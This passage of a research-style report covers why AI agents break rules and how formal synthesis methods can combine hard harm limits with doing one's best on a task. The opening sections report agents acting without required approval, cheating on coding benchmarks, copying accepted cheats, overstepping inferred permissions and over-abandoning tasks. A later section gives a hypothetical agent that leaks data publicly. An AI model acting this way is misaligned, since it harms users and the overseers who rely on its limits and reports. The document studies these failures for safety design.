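An agent can also break a rule because it has lost the instruction. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes that the large inbox triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. But the question itself reminded the agent of the instruction, and a model's description of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. Losing the instruction can't explain cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems, because the rule stayed in the agent's instructions throughout.

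Agents' misreading of what they are allowed to do explains more of their overstepping. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared harmless requests with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents kept to stated limits but often guessed wrongly when they had to infer them. Likewise, in Zhang's impossible tasks, a forged permission was the only message that led to edits.

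Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat also acts as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Measurements of the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, are consistent with this. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat unlabeled. However, the margins of error overlap, and most agents copied cheats even when the record marked them as rejected, so they may simply have learned from the record how to pass.

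Training can teach a model to misread, so misreading and training are not entirely separate explanations. In another part of their study, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models they had first taught to avoid harm learned to comply anyway. In 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. An agent that appears to have misunderstood its authority may have done so because training rewarded such misunderstandings.

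Sometimes the agent fails to see the danger. In most OpenSkillRisk runs where agents took the risky step, they gave no sign of having noticed the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro took that step without noticing the risk in 48.7% of runs and knowingly in 4.2%. Stricter rules about known dangers would not help when the agent misses the risk. In BAITBENCH, by contrast, most of the agents that cheated had recognized the shortcut.

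None of the criteria discussed earlier describes these agents well. With the same harness in both studies, Claude Opus 4.6 took the shortcut in 76.1% of its BAITBENCH runs, the highest rate of the seven agents, and abandoned 21.7% of its OpenSkillRisk tasks, the second-highest rate of the 15 combinations. A generally reckless or timid model would lean the same way in both. In BAITBENCH, though, the agent sees a score to raise and nobody obvious to harm, while in OpenSkillRisk it sees a suspicious file and no score. That difference could explain the results, but the studies also used different kinds of task, so confirming it would require an experiment that varied the score and the danger within one task.

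## How can a limit on harm be combined with doing one's best?

A designer can state separately what the agent must never do and what it should try to achieve. The agent then discards every strategy that could break the limit and does its best with those that remain.

Let *L* be a hard limit, such as "no data is lost", and let φ be the task. The agent may use only strategies that enforce *L*:

Allowed(*L*) = {σ : play(σ, γ) satisfies *L* for every γ in Γ}

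Among these, it picks one that no other allowed strategy dominates with respect to φ. In the migration example, if only success counts for the task:

| Strategy | Could it lose data? | Where the migration succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY | No | First environment | Chosen |
| STOP | No | Nowhere | Dominated by RETRY |
| FORCE | Yes, on a faulty disk | First and second environments | Discarded |

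The limit also excludes the strategy that retries and then forces the migration. The agent therefore retries the server and reports the problem if it gets no answer.

This layered rule doesn't use probabilities, so it selects RETRY even if the server comes back on only one night in a thousand. If the agent compared payoffs instead of only success, neither RETRY nor STOP would dominate the other, and the agent could choose either. Abate and colleagues' robust policies also apply a worst-case condition before dominance, but they require the best worst case available, which only STOP reaches, while a fixed limit can also allow RETRY.

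### Why the limit works when a longer goal did not

The same words, "no data is lost", changed nothing when the designer added them to the goal. What differs is the runs they apply to:

- As part of the goal: σ succeeds against γ if play(σ, γ) satisfies φ ∧ *L*.
- As a hard limit: the agent may use σ only if play(σ, γ) satisfies *L* for every γ.

Harm in a run that fails anyway makes no difference to the longer goal, but the hard limit covers failed runs too. One run with data loss is enough to exclude a strategy. The agent must apply the limit before it compares strategies by dominance, which would otherwise eliminate the strategies that protect the data.

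The limit on harm also still applies after the task has become impossible, when best effort alone would allow any legal move. Admissible winning strategies preserve only a guarantee of success, which this agent doesn't have at the start. But the agent can guarantee from the start that it will lose no data.

If the limit says that something must never happen, a synthesis tool can apply the layered rule in three steps:

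1. Mark the situations in which the harm has happened. Then mark every situation where the agent has to move and all its moves could lead to a marked situation. Repeat until no new marks appear.
2. Delete every agent move that could lead to a marked situation.
3. Solve the hostile and cooperative games on the remaining graph.

For the migration, the tool has to split the situation "over" into "reported" and "data lost". It marks only "data lost" and deletes the forced migrations. In the cooperative game, a retry can then lead from "start" to "ready" and on to success, so the agent retries. After a silence, the agent can only report. If the start is unmarked, the remaining graph is an ordinary game, so a non-dominated strategy exists. The extra marking takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

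### A floor under the payoff

A designer who has payoffs and some probabilities can replace the dominance step with an average. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, look for strategies that meet two conditions:

- The payoff never falls below a set floor, whatever the environment does.
- The average payoff is high if the environment behaves as expected.

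With a floor of 1, the migration agent may use RETRY or STOP but not FORCE. RETRY averages 1 + 9*p*, where *p* is the probability that the server returns, and STOP scores 2. The agent retries if *p* is above 1/9 and stops if it is below. With a floor of 2, only STOP is allowed.

Any floor above −100 and up to 1 gives the same result, so the designer doesn't need an exact figure. The agent also no longer needs to know how often disks fail. If it misjudges the server's chances, it may waste a point or miss a migration, but it won't lose the data.

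Bruyère and colleagues illustrate the idea with a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes:

| Plan | Average time | Always within 60 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 minutes | No |
| Bicycle | 45 minutes | Yes |
| Train, but go home for the bicycle after three delays in a row | About 37 minutes | Yes, 58 at most |

The train plan requires memory, because the commuter has to count delays.

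For tasks like this, the tool first expands the graph so that each situation includes the cost so far, and deletes every move after which the agent could no longer guarantee arriving within the limit. All strategies on the remaining graph are safe, so the tool then looks for the one with the lowest average cost. The running time grows with the numerical value of the limit, so a limit of 1,000,000 can take far longer than one of 1,000. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that avoids this growth.

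A floor can also determine how often to retry, which dominance did not do in the game of asking for help. In another of Bruyère and colleagues' games, each try costs 2 and succeeds half of the time, and a fallback that always works costs 6. Retrying until a try succeeds has the lowest average cost, 4, but no upper limit. If the total must stay below 13, the agent can try up to three times before it uses the fallback. This plan costs 4.25 on average and never more than 12.

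Some tasks never end, and their payoff is a long-run average. Brenguier and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn 1 per step with certainty or take a risky route. The route averages about 1.86 per step if the environment behaves as expected, but a hostile environment can hold the agent there without paying anything. The designer wants at least ⅓ in every case and an average of at least 1.5. Neither option alone provides both, but a combination does:

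1. Take the risky route for *K* steps.
2. If the average over those steps was above ⅓, repeat step 1.
3. Otherwise, play safe for *L* steps and then return to step 1.

This meets both conditions with suitable values of *K* and *L*. It works because later earnings make up for a bad stretch, though not for a destroyed database.

These methods require a model of how the environment usually behaves. The method in *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (Raskin and Tsai, 2024) needs only recorded sequences of events, provided that the agent's actions don't influence the environment. One program fills in the agent's responses to each recorded sequence to maximize the average reward while keeping the hard limit guaranteed. A second program generalizes these responses into a complete strategy. Finding the best responses is NP-complete, even when the moves that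 respect the hard limit are already known. In the migration, 20 nights of records without a disk failure could change how often the agent retries, but could not make it risk the data.

### Goals in several tiers

The limit "no data is lost" doesn't require the agent to report anything, so the layered rule would let the agent do nothing after a silence if that were an option. De Giacomo and colleagues' tiered goals can include the report. At every point, the agent must guarantee the hardest tier it can. If possible, it must also keep a harder tier achievable without giving up that guarantee.

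In one example, a robot works in a circular building where a manager may close the gates to the laboratories. The lowest tier of its task is to clean Office D. The next is to clean Laboratory II as well, and the highest is to clean the laboratory before the office. The robot could try for the highest tier, but the manager might lock it in a laboratory before it reached the office. It therefore goes through the other offices to Office D, cleans it, and continues to the laboratory if the gate is still open. The robot gives up the highest tier, even though it was possible, because pursuing it would have put the lowest tier at risk.

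The tool computes such a strategy by solving the hostile and cooperative games for each tier and a combined game for each pair of tiers. Ten tiers need 45 combined games, which the tool can solve in parallel. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the length of the objectives, as it is for a single goal. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments.

The published algorithm is stricter than the definition. In the migration example, the definition selects RETRY if the lower tier is "lose no data, and either migrate or report" and the higher one is "lose no data, and migrate". But in the combined game, the algorithm accepts a move only if each reply either keeps both tiers within reach together or makes the higher one impossible. If the server stays silent, neither condition holds, because a forced migration might still succeed but would put the lower tier at risk.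 The algorithm therefore rejects the retry and can report immediately. With only one retry available, a simple fix is to accept a move if the lower tier stays secure after every reply and some reply brings both tiers within reach.

If retries are unlimited, no strategy satisfies the definition, although De Giacomo and colleagues state that a suitable strategy always exists. After each silence, the agent would have to retry to keep the migration possible, but it would also have to stop eventually to guarantee the lower tier. Limiting the number of retries removes this conflict.

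### Guaranteeing as many goals as possible

Tiers require a ranking in which each goal includes the previous one. Cao and colleagues instead start from separate weighted objectives. They maximize either the total weight guaranteed in advance (the guaranteed value) or the total weight achieved in the worst run (the observed value).

To maximize the guaranteed value, the tool sorts all sets of objectives by total weight and tests them from the heaviest down until it finds one that the agent can enforce. With 20 objectives, there are about a million sets. The best algorithm for observed value works through the totals from highest to lowest and avoids repeated work by building each solution on the previous one. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, which can be enormous.

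An incremental version also has the agent aim higher when events go well. Suppose the robot that visits numbered rooms was guaranteed to visit two rooms and has just visited Room 2. It can continue to Room 3 or go through a newly available door to Rooms 4 and 5. Under the incremental version, the robot takes the door and visits three rooms in total.

Cao and colleagues tested their tool on 1,145 specifications from a synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 objectives that no strategy could guarantee together. With a 300-second limit on a laptop, it maximized guaranteed value in 1,060 cases. The three algorithms for observed value each solved between 1,005 and 1,008. One difficulty for them is the number of combinations, since there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 objectives out of 20. Observed value was higher than guaranteed value in only 16 cases, so committing to a fixed set of objectives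 in advance usually lost no value on these benchmarks.

A designer can also turn certain objectives into hard limits by requiring the tool to guarantee them before it maximizes the rest. Cao and colleagues count an objective as met once any finite beginning of the run meets it, so "no data is lost" counts as met at the first step, before the agent has done anything. The designer should instead write "the attempt ends with the data intact".

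RETRY and STOP still tie under this limit, and the incremental version doesn't separate them either. It requires the agent to secure as much as possible in each situation it reaches, and an agent that reports immediately never reaches a situation where it could secure more. The designer would still need dominance to break the tie.

### When the agent cannot guarantee the limit

Suppose the old machine may also fail before morning and destroy any data still on it. Then no strategy guarantees that the data survives, so the layered rule leaves no strategy to choose from.

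Falling back on best effort is dangerous here. If the lowest tier can't be guaranteed, De Giacomo and colleagues' agent pursues the highest tier that is possible, so after a failed retry it forces the migration. Applying dominance to the limit itself doesn't rule out forcing, because FORCE saves the data and RETRY loses it if the old machine fails and the new disk is sound.

An agent that has probabilities can limit the chance of harm instead. Researchers often model this as a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a set limit. If the cost is 1 when the data is lost and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of losing the data.

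For a known model, a computer can solve this as a linear program. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

maximize the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × reward(*s*, *a*)

subject to: the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × cost(*s*, *a*) ≤ budget

Further equations require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the end. In each state, the agent then chooses actions in proportion to their values of *x*, so its choices may be random.

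In the migration, let the server return with a probability of 30% and the third environment have a probability of 3%, as before. If the old machine fails on 1% of nights, independently of the rest, the chances of losing the data are:

| Strategy | Chance of losing the data |
|---|---|
| RETRY | 0.7% |
| STOP | 1.0% |
| FORCE | 3.0% |

RETRY is now the safest strategy, because a successful migration rescues the data from the old machine. With a budget of 0.7%, the agent always retries, and with any lower budget the problem again has no solution. Raising the budget only slightly, to 1%, leads the agent to force the migration on about 13% of nights, because that increases its average payoff. An agent that maximizes under a bound will use up whatever risk the bound allows, so the designer should set the budget close to the lowest achievable figure.

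Such a bound is weaker than a hard limit because, as Bruyère and colleagues point out, methods of this kind make bad outcomes unlikely but don't rule them out. The bound also holds only if the probabilities are right. If the third environment were twice as likely as the agent thought, the agent would lose data more often than the budget permits.

Another option is to limit the agent's actions instead of the outcome. The agent can always obey the rule "never move the only copy of the data", because it can always report instead. The rule prevents the agent from destroying the data, but it doesn't protect the data from the old machine.

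### Conflicting, missing and excessive limits

Limits can be achievable separately but not together. Suppose the agent must lose no data and must also empty the old machine by morning, when its lease ends. It can meet the first limit by leaving the machine alone or the second by wiping it, but if the server stays down and the new disk is faulty, no strategy satisfies both. Weighting the limits would determine which one the agent gives up, but several minor limits could then outweigh a major one. Tiers avoid this if the designer makes "lose no data" the base tier and puts both limits together in the tier above. The agent then retries and empties the old machine only if it has a backup.

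Harm that nobody foresaw is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent thinks of UPLOAD, which copies the database to a public file-sharing site and then migrates it. The copy prevents data loss in all three environments, and the migration succeeds whenever the disk is sound. UPLOAD therefore respects the limit and dominates RETRY, so the layered rule excludes RETRY in favour of a strategy that makes the data public. The limit doesn't cover exposure, and dominance leads the agent to use any harmful shortcut that the limits don't forbid.

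A list of permitted actions would exclude UPLOAD even if nobody had thought of it, along with any helpful actions nobody had thought of. A quantilizer would rarely use UPLOAD if trusted operators rarely do, but it limits only the average harm. The agent could also ask the operator, which helps if it recognizes that a public copy might matter to them.

Limits can also exclude too much. A rule against sending requests to a failed server removes RETRY and leaves only STOP, so giving up becomes the best the agent can do. A designer can detect this before using the agent by deleting the forbidden moves and solving the cooperative game. If the agent can't reach the goal from the start even with full cooperation, the limits have made the task impossible, and removing them one at a time may show which is responsible. This test doesn't detect vague cautions, such as the guard instructions that made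 Liu and colleagues' agents needlessly defensive.

Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that halts halfway through a migration may leave two incomplete copies. The three-step method accounts for this if the model includes what happens after each partial step, because the agent then won't start anything it can't finish or undo safely. If an operator may interrupt the agent at any time, the designer must include interruption among the environment's moves.

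### The rules that developers write

AI companies write their limits mostly in ordinary language. Microsoft AI opened a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation in September 2026, and the code should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

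This corresponds to the first step of the layered rule, which excludes strategies that break a rule, however likely they are to succeed. Agents also need an easy way to comply, such as the stop option that reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

But an instruction to fail rather than break the rules doesn't settle whether an agent should RETRY or STOP, since it permits both. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would comply. Following the instruction also depends on what counts as working around a rule. Calling a server again after it failed to answer is ordinary persistence, but trying another password after it denied access is a workaround. An agent that sees only an error message may not be able to tell whether the server failed or denied access.

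Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes combining fixed permissions with trained judgment. Users can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they might let the agent read their calendar but require approval before it invites anyone. A block works like deleting a move from the graph, except that it applies to a type of action, not its consequences, so blocking "delete file" would not stop an agent from overwriting the file.

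People start to ignore approval requests when a task needs dozens of them, so Anthropic's coding agent can present its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. This amounts to approving a strategy, although a written plan rarely covers every possible history.

Anthropic relies on training to cover whatever the plan leaves out. It puts its model Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company's written principles for Claude also favour "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that Claude adjusts to the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't show whether Claude pauses at the right moments.

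Anthropic acknowledges that an agent can pause too often or too rarely, and that the developer has to strike a balance. With the formal methods, the designer has to set that balance explicitly by stating which harms count, whether a limit must hold in every environment or only with high probability, and how small a chance of success still justifies an attempt. A general instruction to be careful leaves these choices to the model. Outsiders can't easily check how well the model makes them, because Anthropic notes that no rigorous, standardized test compares how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty.
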